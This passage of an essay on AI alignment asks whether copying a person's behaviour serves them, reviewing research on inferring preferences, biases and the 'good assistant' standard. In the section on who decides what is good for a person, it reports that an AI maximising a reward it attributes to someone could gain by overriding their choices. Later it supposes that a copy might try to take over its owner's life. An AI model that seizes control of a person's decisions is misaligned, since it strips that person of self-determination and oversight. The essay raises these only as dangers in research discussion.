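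When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any explanation that fits into a program for the policy. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy.

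The first three explanations come close to that minimum. To build the rational one, a program needs only the policy and an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational and indifferent explanations need similarly short additions. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes little extra code, so any sensible explanation has an absurd opposite that is about as simple. If the sensible explanation is that Ruth wants to be treated and the leaflet misled her, the opposite is that she wants to go untreated and nearly everything she does for her health is a mistake.

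Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person and in which situations. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy has 10,000 symbols. The three absurd explanations might need 10,050, and a sensible one 12,000, so the razor would favour the absurd ones. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

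This problem doesn't arise for a copy. The proof assumes that the AI already knows the person's policy perfectly, and someone who only wants to copy Ruth needs nothing more. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains that when two theories always make the same predictions, either will do for predicting. Someone who wants to correct Ruth still has to choose between them. A list of known biases can help, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it may leave out important ones.

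Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple normative assumptions will be enough for the search to succeed. These are assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of them, because they judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. One candidate is that rewording a description cannot change what the treatment is worth to Ruth. This assumption would rule out the rational explanation in the table.

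Calling a copy of Ruth aligned requires an assumption about her mistakes, even though copying her requires no theory of them. The paper measures regret, the gap between the best reward a person could have obtained and the reward they did obtain. If Ruth is rational or indifferent in the ways described, copying her produces no regret. If she is anti-rational, she loses a full unit of reward at every step, the most possible. Anyone who defines alignment as copying therefore has to set the anti-rational explanation aside. Hardly anyone would object to that, but it is still a normative assumption that can't be inferred from her behaviour.

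Doing without a theory of mistakes also has a practical drawback, because the copy has to reproduce everything. Dai complained that an imitator would waste effort on irrelevant quirks, such as errors that come from human physiology or an image that stirs a memory. A goal-directed AI could model people only as closely as its goal required, so a dangerous one might be built before a safe imitator. Cohen replied that an imperfect copy's errors will mostly concern such quirks, because the task at hand determines most of what people do. Cohen thought that losing the quirks would be safe, and that biases everyone shares would emerge from modelling the shortcuts people take when they plan.

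Cohen's reply may be enough for safety, but a copy that loses Ruth's quirks no longer has her policy. Deciding which quirks are irrelevant also brings back the question that copying was supposed to avoid. For example, Ruth's sensitivity to wording, which looks like a quirk, determines whether she has the treatment.

### Nobody else decides what is good for Ruth

A list of Ruth's mistakes would depend partly on who wrote it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A judgement of irrationality therefore partly reflects the judge's culture, personality and history. Asking Ruth to judge her own mistakes doesn't remove the difficulty, because the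 order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

An AI that acted on such a judgement could also have a reason to take control. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is not fully rational, an AI that maximises the reward it attributes to them can always get more of that reward by overriding their choices. Suppose the AI concludes that Ruth wants savings above all. Left alone, she would save $20,000 in five years, but if the AI controlled every purchase, she would save $50,000. By the AI's measure it should take over, even if its conclusion about Ruth is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. A faithful copy of Ruth has no such measure to maximise and spends what she would spend.

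In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth makes a positive case for copying, starting by imagining a technology that scans a person's brain and runs it as a faster program. Wyeth expects most such programs to care at least a little about their originals, and some to share their aims almost completely. If so, a more capable agent can be closely aligned with a less capable one. Wyeth suspects copying may be the only way to do this, because people's values come from them and cannot exist without them. On this view, there is no general set of "human values" for an AI to learn, only the values of particular people. Imitation learning would build the program gradually, by observing the person instead of scanning them.

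A shorter post, *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, makes an engineering argument for imitation. An aligned AI has to represent a person in enough detail to understand their values, and it also has to be motivated by those values, which is surprisingly hard to arrange. A faithful model of the person needs only the representation, because when it runs, it pursues the person's values the same way the person does.

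Dai replied that this depends on an unsettled question in metaethics, the study of what value judgements rest on. If there are facts about how to turn someone's vague and conflicting preferences into definite ones, an AI could in principle use them to work out which flat Ruth should prefer, but a copy of Ruth might never do so, for lack of ability or interest. If there are no such facts, Dai thinks that running a copy of the person is the only way to build an AI aligned with them. Wyeth leans towards the second view, and adds that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so finding them out means running the mind. Dai doubts that anyone should base a plan on either answer while philosophers still disagree so widely.

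If Wyeth is right, the argument supports a whole-conduct copy, because the program in the thought experiment remembers, learns and changes its mind. A choice-by-choice copy does none of these things. It also lets outsiders influence its choices, since whoever writes the leaflet can determine whether the copy accepts the treatment.

A whole-conduct copy also has difficulties, several of which Wyeth acknowledges. Many of a person's values are about that person in particular. Ruth wants to live in the flat herself, so a program that thought it was Ruth might want a home of its own. If its owner forced it to work constantly without pay, it might even try to take over her life. Christiano's version of copying avoids part of this problem because it predicts what Ruth would do if she were operating the AI in her own interest.

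The copy would also drift from Ruth, because once it starts running it has experiences she doesn't, and the faster it runs, the more of them it has. Wyeth thinks it would have to keep studying her to keep understanding what she wants. When a commenter predicted that a fast copy would soon diverge, Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The commenter suspected that this is mostly because people judge the change by the values they have now. Even if Wyeth is right about a single life, Ruth and her copy would change separately. Each could endorse its own changes and reject the other's, and their policies would no longer be equal.

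## The case that copying a person's mistakes does not serve the person

Copying Ruth may be safe and may leave her in charge, yet do her little good. The objection runs as follows:

1. An AI is aligned with a person only if it serves that person, which means advancing what matters to them.
2. Some of a person's choices fail to advance what matters to them, judged by their own standards.
3. A faithful copy makes those choices too.
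4. So an AI can copy a person faithfully without being aligned with them.

The first premise would be too strict if it required success every time, since Ruth's accountant can make a mistake on her tax return and still be working for her. A copy that buys a rowing machine because Ruth would have bought one is different, because it has made no mistake at its own job, which is to imitate her.

Making her own decisions, including bad ones, is probably one of the things that matter to Ruth, and a defender of copying could argue that this is a reason to copy her mistakes. But when she makes a mistake herself, she at least exercises her own judgement and may learn something, whereas she mostly just bears the consequences when a machine makes it for her while she is at work.

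### Predicting behaviour while hoping for something else

In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably restocks milk and finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to limit how many they ate by buying only a few small bags. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those, until the owner is eating far more than they want to.

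An inversion problem arises when designers care about a mental state, such as what the owner wants, but have data only on behaviour, so they must infer the state from the behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return and uses physics to convert that time into a distance. Inferring wants from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how wants produce behaviour. More data would improve the pantry's predictions of what its owner will eat, but it would not supply that theory.

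The pantry is weaker evidence against faithful copying than it first appears, because it learns from what the owner eats and uses that to decide what to buy. The owner bought small bags as a precaution, and an AI that faithfully copied the owner's shopping would have done the same. The danger is in copying only part of what someone does. If Ruth deletes the shopping apps from her phone to stop herself from buying things at midnight, an AI that learned only from her purchases would copy the midnight shopping without the precaution.

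The same paper's radiology example is more direct. Software that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' readings of earlier X-rays, because developers rarely have a more objective record of what was wrong with the patient. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and the software learns from their tired judgements as well as their fresh ones. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

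Suppose a radiologist misreads 4 per cent of X-rays early in a shift and 5 per cent late in it. A copy that can't tell early from late will misread somewhere between 4 and 5 per cent throughout, so it will make more mistakes than the radiologist does early in the shift. A copy that smooths out the radiologist's inconsistencies would avoid many of the occasional errors but keep the habitual ones. Baseball umpires, for example, habitually call strikes in an oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval.

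The third premise therefore holds fully for a choice-by-choice copy and only partly for the other two. But even a whole-conduct copy makes each mistake the first time, and it doesn't correct errors that the person never notices.

### Choices that conflict with what people want

The second premise needs evidence that people's behaviour conflicts with their own standards. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India, even after the auditors allowed for how interesting users found the posts. Yet when asked how much they wanted to see each post, users gave similar answers for both groups of friends.

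People may tell a survey what sounds fair, but the users' quick choices also conflicted with their slower ones. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll through posts. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure appeared to increase the bias.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers of algorithms trained on behaviour mistakenly treat users' revealed preferences as normative preferences, meaning what users would rationally prefer. The two can differ. Most smokers want to quit, for example, and Netflix users tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream lowbrow ones.

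The Netflix example proves little by itself, because adding a serious film to a list takes little effort, and the person may enjoy lighter films more. A cited experiment on Facebook use is more persuasive. People who were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks reported greater well-being and used Facebook 22 per cent less afterwards. They had tried going without it and still used it less when they were free to go back, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

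### By whose standards is a choice a mistake?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) raises three problems with aligning an AI to people's revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction, an extreme preference for the present or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want less.

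Gabriel is discussing an AI that infers preferences, but a copy would reproduce the same behaviour. Not all of these problems support the second premise. Harm through ignorance or addiction supports it, because people often agree that such choices were mistakes. Malice does not, because if Ruth wants to spite a neighbour, an AI that helps her may be serving her very well, and the neighbour is the one with grounds for complaint. Adaptive preferences are harder to classify. A man who has never had a decent home may be content with a damp room, so copying his choice of room violates no standard he now holds. To call it a failure, a critic would have to appeal to what he deserves or to what he would want if he had had better prospects.

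Relying on a person's own standards avoids some of these disputes, but those standards can change within a single episode. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, which come one step after exercising, have a reward of 30. The person divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

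Ruth's rowing machine may have had the same history. If so, it is unclear whether her mistake was buying it or not using it. Skalse and Abate point out that with preferences like these, there is no single clear sense in which one policy is better than another. But before the purchase, Ruth would rank buying a machine and leaving it unused below not buying one, and afterwards, when she no longer wants to row, she would still rather have the money. A copy that buys the machine and then ignores it therefore produces an outcome that is bad by both standards.

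### Working out what someone wanted from the route they took

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

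The experiments use a small grid of streets where a simulated agent looks for somewhere to eat, with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop to choose from. An agent called Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the doughnut shops and she eats there instead. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

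Alice's behaviour makes sense if she discounts the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of anything *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how strongly she favours the present. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so she takes $100 today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because they feel like $3.44 and $3.23.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead her into the doughnut shop. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 when she arrives and −10 one step later, while the café is worth −10 on arrival and 20 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 in total and the doughnut 0. She starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. With *k* at 1, the café is then worth 1.19 to her and the doughnut 0.5, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth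 5 and the café, now two steps away, only 1.67, so she goes in.

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change on the way. Beth, a sophisticated agent, foresees the change and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop.

The program considers many possible agents. Each is a combination of how much the agent likes each restaurant, what it believes about which ones are open, whether and how strongly it discounts the future, whether it foresees its own changes of mind, and how randomly it acts. The program then weighs the possibilities using Bayes' rule:

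P(agent | route) ∝ P(route | agent) × P(agent)

The program gives more weight to agents that would have been likely to take the observed route. From Alice's route, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's route is that she was heading there without knowing, and settled for the café.

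Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, the judges weren't shown the earlier visits or told that the agent was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The program's three leading explanations for each route were the same as the judges', and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both.

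In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts on two outings and go to the café on one, by Beth's roundabout route. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that ignored changes of mind inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as random. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is compatible with an even split. That figure is also a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable with the program's 59 per cent, which is a degree of confidence.

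The experiments show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, because nobody could ask an invented agent what it wanted. Still, they show how an AI can imitate someone accurately without serving them well. A faithful copy of the agent in the third experiment, sent out for lunch in the same conditions, would bring back doughnuts two times in three. If the agent really prefers the café, those lunches are mistakes, even though the copy matches the agent's policy exactly.

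### Does the objection need a better alternative?

Finding the mistakes may be much harder than this small example suggests. Skalse and Abate prove that when someone discounts the future in a way that allows such changes of mind, even unlimited observation generally can't reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is more general. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a very mild error in the assumed theory of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also finds that small errors can be disastrous in theory, but identifies reasonable assumptions under which they do less harm.

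These results don't refute the argument against copying, because a choice can be a mistake even if no machine can identify it. But if every attempt to correct mistakes did more harm than copying them, people would have little practical reason to stop copying. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that partial success would be enough. An automated pantry could order plenty of vegetables even if it were less clear what its owner's appetite for Doritos means. Designers could also compare quick behaviour, such as clicks, with slower behaviour, such as reading to the end, and survey a small group of people to learn where the two differ.

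One small trial supports this kind of partial correction. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a personal AI agent that infers a user's motives from what they do on their computer. If a student who is short of time has a chatbot do her homework, for example, the agent might infer that she wants to learn and protect time for study. The agent observed 12 people for at least four days each and then proposed actions it could take for them. In 140 ratings, participants judged that proposals based on inferred motives met their underlying needs better than proposals made without inferring motives, and were just as useful immediately. The trial was short, and the ratings don't measure whether following the proposals improved anyone's life.

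Asking people to describe their preferences is not an easy substitute for observing their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. An agent that saw only their past choices predicted 74 per cent of their later ones, compared with 71 per cent for an agent that saw only the instructions. But the experiment judged agents by how well they predicted later choices, so correctly predicting a mistake counted as a success. The result shows that choices are informative, but not that an AI should repeat them.

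### What regret can show

Regret seems to be direct evidence that a choice fell short of the person's own standards. In *Saving Regret* (2018), Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues report a 2016 survey of about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79. They asked participants to think back to about age 45 and say whether they would save more, about the same or less if they could do it again.

People can wish they had saved more without considering what they would have given up, so the researchers reminded half the participants that saving more would have meant spending less. The reminder reduced the share who said they would have saved more from 66.6 to 60.9 per cent. The researchers then asked everyone who wished they had saved more what they would have cut, and let them change their answer if they could not have cut anything. After this, 58.5 per cent still wished they had saved more, and only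 1.7 per cent wished they had saved less. This suggests that an AI that had faithfully copied how these people saved at 45 would have disappointed most of them.

But people may regret not saving more because of what happened to them later. Among those who had suffered a financial setback, such as unemployment or illness, and had no unexpected good fortune, 73.4 per cent had this regret. Among those who had only good fortune, such as an inheritance or successful investments, the figure was 36.2 per cent. Measures of procrastination explained little of the regret. Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*, also found that regret in both countries was mainly associated with economic shocks and had little or no connection with procrastination.

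In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) cite the survey when arguing that people need help with their decisions. But they also hold that later events, or later changes in what a person wants, do not make an earlier decision worse. By that test, 58.5 per cent overestimates how many people made a mistake, because some saved sensibly and were unlucky.

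Some people who suffered a setback may still have chosen badly. Setbacks are common. Americans of the baby-boom generation averaged 5.6 spells of unemployment between the ages of 18 and 48. Someone who saved as if setbacks could never happen to them made a mistake at the time. Evans and colleagues represent this kind of mistake as a false belief. Börsch-Supan and colleagues know of no data on how likely people thought such setbacks were over their lifetimes, so the survey can't be used to tell which people were unlucky and which were overconfident.

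Regret can also change without any change in a person's luck. *Financial regret at older ages and longevity awareness*, by Hurwitz and Mitchell, reports a controlled experiment that told older Americans the objective odds of surviving to later ages. This increased their regret about not having guaranteed lifetime income by 43 per cent. The result fits the reply that regret reflects information people got later. But it also gives some support to the objection, because people could have looked up similar odds before deciding. If those odds would have changed their choice, the original choice fell short of their own standards.

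The answer also depends on when someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an AI's actions partly by whether the person, given their preferences at the time of evaluation, would endorse the whole course of events. Ruth might therefore resent the rowing machine in June but be grateful for it in December if she has taken up rowing by then.

Her regret is better evidence of a mistake if it concerns something she could have known when she bought the machine. If she injured her back a week later, she was unlucky, and a copy that made the same purchase would have done nothing wrong. If she already had two unused exercise bikes in her garage, she had good reason to expect she wouldn't use the machine, and a copy that ordered it anyway would have served her badly.

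## Two alternatives to copying: the person's reflective choice, and the duties of a good assistant

An AI has two main alternatives to copying Ruth. If she already had reason to expect that she wouldn't use the rowing machine, the AI could aim for the choice she would have made if she had thought about that. Or it could stop looking for a single correct choice and treat her as a good assistant would treat someone whose choices conflict.

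### Choosing as the person would after careful thought

Ludwig and colleagues write D(X) for the choice a person actually makes, where X covers the person's tastes and circumstances. They write D\*(X) for the choice the same person would make with all the information they could feasibly get at the time, a full understanding of the situation and careful thought. The error is the difference between the two:

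ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

The subtraction works best when a person is choosing an amount, such as how much to save. When the person can only accept or refuse a treatment, an error means choosing the wrong option.

They call the target reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls used for moral judgement. The person doesn't have to do all the reflecting. If software can tell Ruth in a second what she would have concluded after a weekend with her bank statements, and she acts on it, she has made her reflective choice. Ludwig and colleagues see a trade-off between saving people effort and letting them benefit from making their own decisions.

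Suppose Ruth saves 4 per cent of her pay in half the months and 8 per cent in the other half, but would save 10 per cent if she thought it through. Her colleague Omar saves 5 per cent, but on reflection he would save only 2 per cent until he had paid off his expensive credit-card debt. Ruth's error is −4 percentage points on average, and Omar's is +3.

| Approach | Assumption about the error | Ruth saves | Omar saves |
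|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Zero, or too small to justify interfering | 4% or 8%, as now | 5%, as now |
| Nudging, with a default of 8% | In the same direction for everyone | 8% | 8% |
| Recommender system | Zero on average, given the person and the situation | 6% | 5% |
| Faithful copy | Zero, if the copy is to count as serving the person | 4% or 8%, as now | 5%, as now |

Nudging steers people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. Here the default halves Ruth's error and doubles Omar's. A softer version of the case for nudging assumes only that most people err in the same direction, and accepts that some will end up worse off. Ludwig and colleagues mention that people who are about to be evicted, or who can't afford an important medical procedure, may need to save less. Even Ruth may not gain. She might give up visits to her ageing parents to save more,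 or fail to notice the deduction and borrow to cover the gap.

A recommender system treats a person's choices as correct apart from random noise. It would remove the variation in Ruth's saving but keep the 4-point shortfall, just as a smoothed copy of her would.

A faithful copy chooses D(X), so it makes exactly Ruth's error. Training the copy requires no assumption about that error, because the training doesn't use D\*(X), but claiming that the copy serves her does require one. A defender of copying could answer that alignment depends only on equal policies, not on D\*(X), but would then have to accept that an AI can be aligned with Ruth and still leave her 4 points short every year.

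Some errors have little to do with what people want. Ludwig and colleagues cite New York City data showing that 47 per cent of people summoned to court for low-level offences failed to appear. The city's form was confusing, and when researchers moved the time and place of the hearing to the top, failures fell by 7 percentage points. The people who appeared because of the new form presumably didn't want to risk arrest by staying away. An AI that had faithfully copied them under the old form would have missed court too. The experiment doesn't explain the remaining absences, some of which may have been deliberate.

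### Save More Tomorrow

Ludwig and colleagues use Save More Tomorrow as their model for helping people without deciding for them. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described this retirement programme in 2004. A consultant discussed each worker's finances and recommended a savings rate. Workers who didn't want to save more immediately could instead commit part of their future pay rises to savings.

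In the first trial, 286 of the 315 employees approached (91 per cent) wanted the consultant's help. Of those who met the consultant, 28 per cent increased their savings at once, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose no increase. The planning software usually recommended the largest contribution the rules allowed, and the average worker who heard that figure did nothing. So the consultant first asked how much more each person was willing to save, and limited the recommendation to an increase of 5 per cent unless the person volunteered for more.

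A single default would have hidden these differences. But the figures don't show that each worker reached their reflective choice, and the limit on the advice may have affected what they decided. The programme offered ways to save more, but someone with debts like Omar's might have needed to save less.

The programme also shows a limit of copying past behaviour. If Ruth has spent every pay rise, a copy trained on her record will probably spend the next one. She might gladly have committed it to savings if someone had suggested it, but her record can't show this because nobody did.

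Ludwig and colleagues think algorithms could do the consultant's work for far more people. An algorithm could explain a credit-card contract, estimate someone's risk of losing their job, or point out a common error in reasoning. In one study they cite, students imagined running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on developing a plane, while a competitor already had a better and cheaper one. Of these students, 85 per cent said they would spend the last $1 million. When the question left out the money already spent, most said no. Ludwig and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and its advice was to ignore the money already spent. They didn't test whether this advice would change the students' answers.

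### Testing whether a choice is reflective

An AI that aims for D\*(X) needs a way to tell when a choice is close to D\*(X). Ludwig and colleagues propose a test, which they call imperfect, that gives a small random sample of users further suggestions and different descriptions of the same decision. If a user's choice stays the same, it may be reasonable to assume it is their reflective choice.

Ruth would fail the test on the treatment question because her answer changes with the wording. If she has one reflective choice, at least one of her answers is an error, but the test doesn't show which. She would pass if, after seeing both descriptions, she gave the same answer however the AI presented the options.

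A choice can pass the test and still be unsound. A man who wrongly believes a treatment is poisonous may refuse it however it is described, and may distrust any information that contradicts him. A choice can also fail the test without being a mistake. If two flats would suit Ruth equally well, a small push could change her choice without making her worse off.

Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using what psychologists know about particular biases. A doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row may expect the run to end, so a diagnosis made after a mixture of positive and negative cases is probably closer to the doctor's considered judgement. But psychologists usually know only the direction of such a bias, and correcting the diagnosis with an algorithm would require knowing how much each additional positive case affects it. Working that out is part of the inversion problem, and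 Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that it can't be done from behaviour alone.

### Ranking options only where every description agrees

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007). It ranks two options only when the person's actual choices agree across every way of presenting them, and it doesn't estimate what the person would choose under ideal conditions. Option *x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is also available, regardless of the wording or the other options.

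Someone might answer the disease problem as most people in each group did, choosing the certain rescue of 200 people under one wording and the gamble under the other. The criterion then ranks neither programme above the other. If a third programme would save 150 people for certain, nobody who wants to save lives would choose it over saving 200, whether the outcomes are described as 150 and 200 people saved or as 450 and 400 deaths. An AI following the criterion would rule out the third programme and leave the choice between the first two to the person.

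The criterion also removes cycles. Ruth prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A when she sees them in pairs. Suppose she takes B when she sees all three together. Because she chose B with A available, A no longer ranks above B. B still ranks above C, and C above A, so B is now the only flat with nothing ranked above it. The cycle would break whichever flat she took, because she has to choose one of the three, and the flat she preferred to it in a pair would no longer rank above it.

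This caution limits how far the criterion counts against copying. If Ruth chooses *y* when *x* is available, then by definition *x* does not rank above *y*. So nothing she chooses can rank below another option she had at the time, and the same is true of a faithful copy's choices. The criterion can rule out only the result of a series of choices. If a copy swaps one flat for another until it is back at the original with $30 less, it has reached a position that Ruth would never choose over her starting one, even though the criterion rules out none of the individual swaps.

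Random variation causes a further difficulty. If Ruth accidentally picks the worse of two options once in a thousand times, the criterion can't rank them, because it requires that she never pick the worse one. Someone applying the criterion to real behaviour would have to decide how many slips to allow.

Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If Ruth misread the leaflet and thought that 10 in 100 patients recovered, her refusal would no longer count, and having the treatment would rank above refusing it. This makes the criterion more useful, but someone has to judge which misunderstandings are serious enough to discard a choice. If Ruth understood the number and it frightened her, analysts would not have this reason to discard her refusal.

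### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question the idea of a reflective choice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell's effects would reveal consistent preferences. They object that psychology gives no reason to expect this. The processes that produce people's choices may depend on context even when people make no errors of reasoning, so removing those errors need not produce consistent preferences.

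If Ruth had perfect attention and unlimited powers of reasoning, she would see that the two descriptions of the treatment mean the same thing. But the doctor's letter might still reassure her and the leaflet might still alarm her, because neither feeling depends on a miscalculation. She could work out that her answers conflict, but not which feeling to follow. D\*(X) could then have two values or none, and there would be no single error for an AI to correct.

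The objection is weaker when someone is confused about the facts. People who missed court because they couldn't find the date on the form made a mistake, whether or not they have a perfectly consistent inner self. Omar can also see that paying 25 per cent interest on a debt while earning 4 per cent on his savings costs him money. The objection is strongest for framing effects and cycles, where everyone may agree about the facts, and those are the inconsistencies that a faithful copy most obviously reproduces.

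Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) raise related doubts in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They write about training AI on feedback from many people, but their questions about inconsistency apply equally to one person. Correcting someone's answers requires a model in which some psychological effect hides the person's "true" values. They ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove valuable information, and whether developers could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback.

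They pose these as questions without answering them, but it is easy to see how each danger could arise. They cite research in which people making moral judgements about allocating kidneys could become indecisive. If a developer treated the indecision as noise and inferred a firm ranking, the resulting system would decide confidently where people had found the decision hard. As for abuse, an insurer wanting to avoid paying for Ruth's treatment could attribute her acceptance to bias from the doctor's optimistic wording and count only her refusal as her real preference. A clinic that profits from the treatment could use the same data to argue the opposite.

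These dangers are a reason to show Ruth any proposed correction before acting on it. She may be unable to say what she would choose under ideal conditions, but she can say whether the leaflet told her something important or merely frightened her.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI can sometimes aim to satisfy a person's informed preferences. If Ruth wants a flat because she wrongly believes it is near a station, the AI can try to satisfy the preference she would have if she knew better. It can also consider what she would want after more thought. They argue that this approach fails when a person's values themselves change. Someone might practise a form of music in order to learn to love it, or adopt a new way of life. The later preferences differ from the earlier ones but are not better informed, so more information and thought do not show which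 set the AI should serve.

An AI could serve whatever the person wants now, but it might then succeed by changing what they want. Or it could combine the preferences of the person's past, present and future selves, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the target of alignment for an AI that helps someone with many parts of their life over a long period. Such an AI should instead meet the standards of its role as an assistant. It still has to learn about Ruth's preferences, because a good assistant needs to know them.

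They argue that developers already do something like this but describe it differently. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they typically ask people which of two answers is more helpful, harmless or truthful. The raters are judging how well an answer meets a standard, not saying what they want for their own lives. The assistant still learns from human judgement, but the judgements are about how to help people. A copy of Ruth learns how Ruth behaves, which doesn't teach it how to help her unless she is good at helping herself.

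According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant remains uncertain about what the person wants, and is careful about assuming that a preference in one situation will hold in another. It recognises that some options can't easily be compared, and helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which is best. It understands the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk Ruth out of an angry plan to hurt a neighbour, and might refuse to take part.

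Under these standards, the assistant would notice that Ruth cancelled her treatment after reading the same odds in different words. It would raise this with her before treating the cancellation as final, and it would not rebook the appointment without telling her. It could show her the two descriptions side by side, explain that they give the same chance of recovery, and ask whether anything else in the leaflet had changed her mind. If she still wanted to cancel, it would respect that.

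The assistant could point out that Ruth's three preferences about the flats can't all guide one decision, then set out the rent and commuting time of all three together. It might ask whether she had considered how much twenty extra minutes a day would add up to over a year. It wouldn't pick one of her three comparisons and declare the others mistaken. For the raffle tickets, it could ask whether she wanted the better chance or the bigger prize.

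All of this takes Ruth's time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a simple score may be good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning travel, because people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or comfort against time. A good assistant would not ask Ruth to reflect on routine purchases such as milk.

They say they can't give a definitive list of standards and that society will have to decide on them collectively. They also don't settle which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable, a question that earlier work hasn't resolved either. And the advice to leave hard choices to the person helps little when the person can't be reached. If a landlord needs an answer by noon and Ruth is on a plane, the assistant has to take the flat or lose it. It might then do best to predict what she would choose, much as a copy would, while preferring an arrangement she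 could still cancel.

The assistant's role may even permit copying on a larger scale. If Ruth understood what a copy would do and still asked for one to handle her shopping, her request would give the assistant a good reason to provide it. The assistant would also have reason to stop if the results harmed her or she changed her mind. Under the proposed definition, however, the copy is aligned whether or not she asked for it.

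### When the AI helps to form the preference

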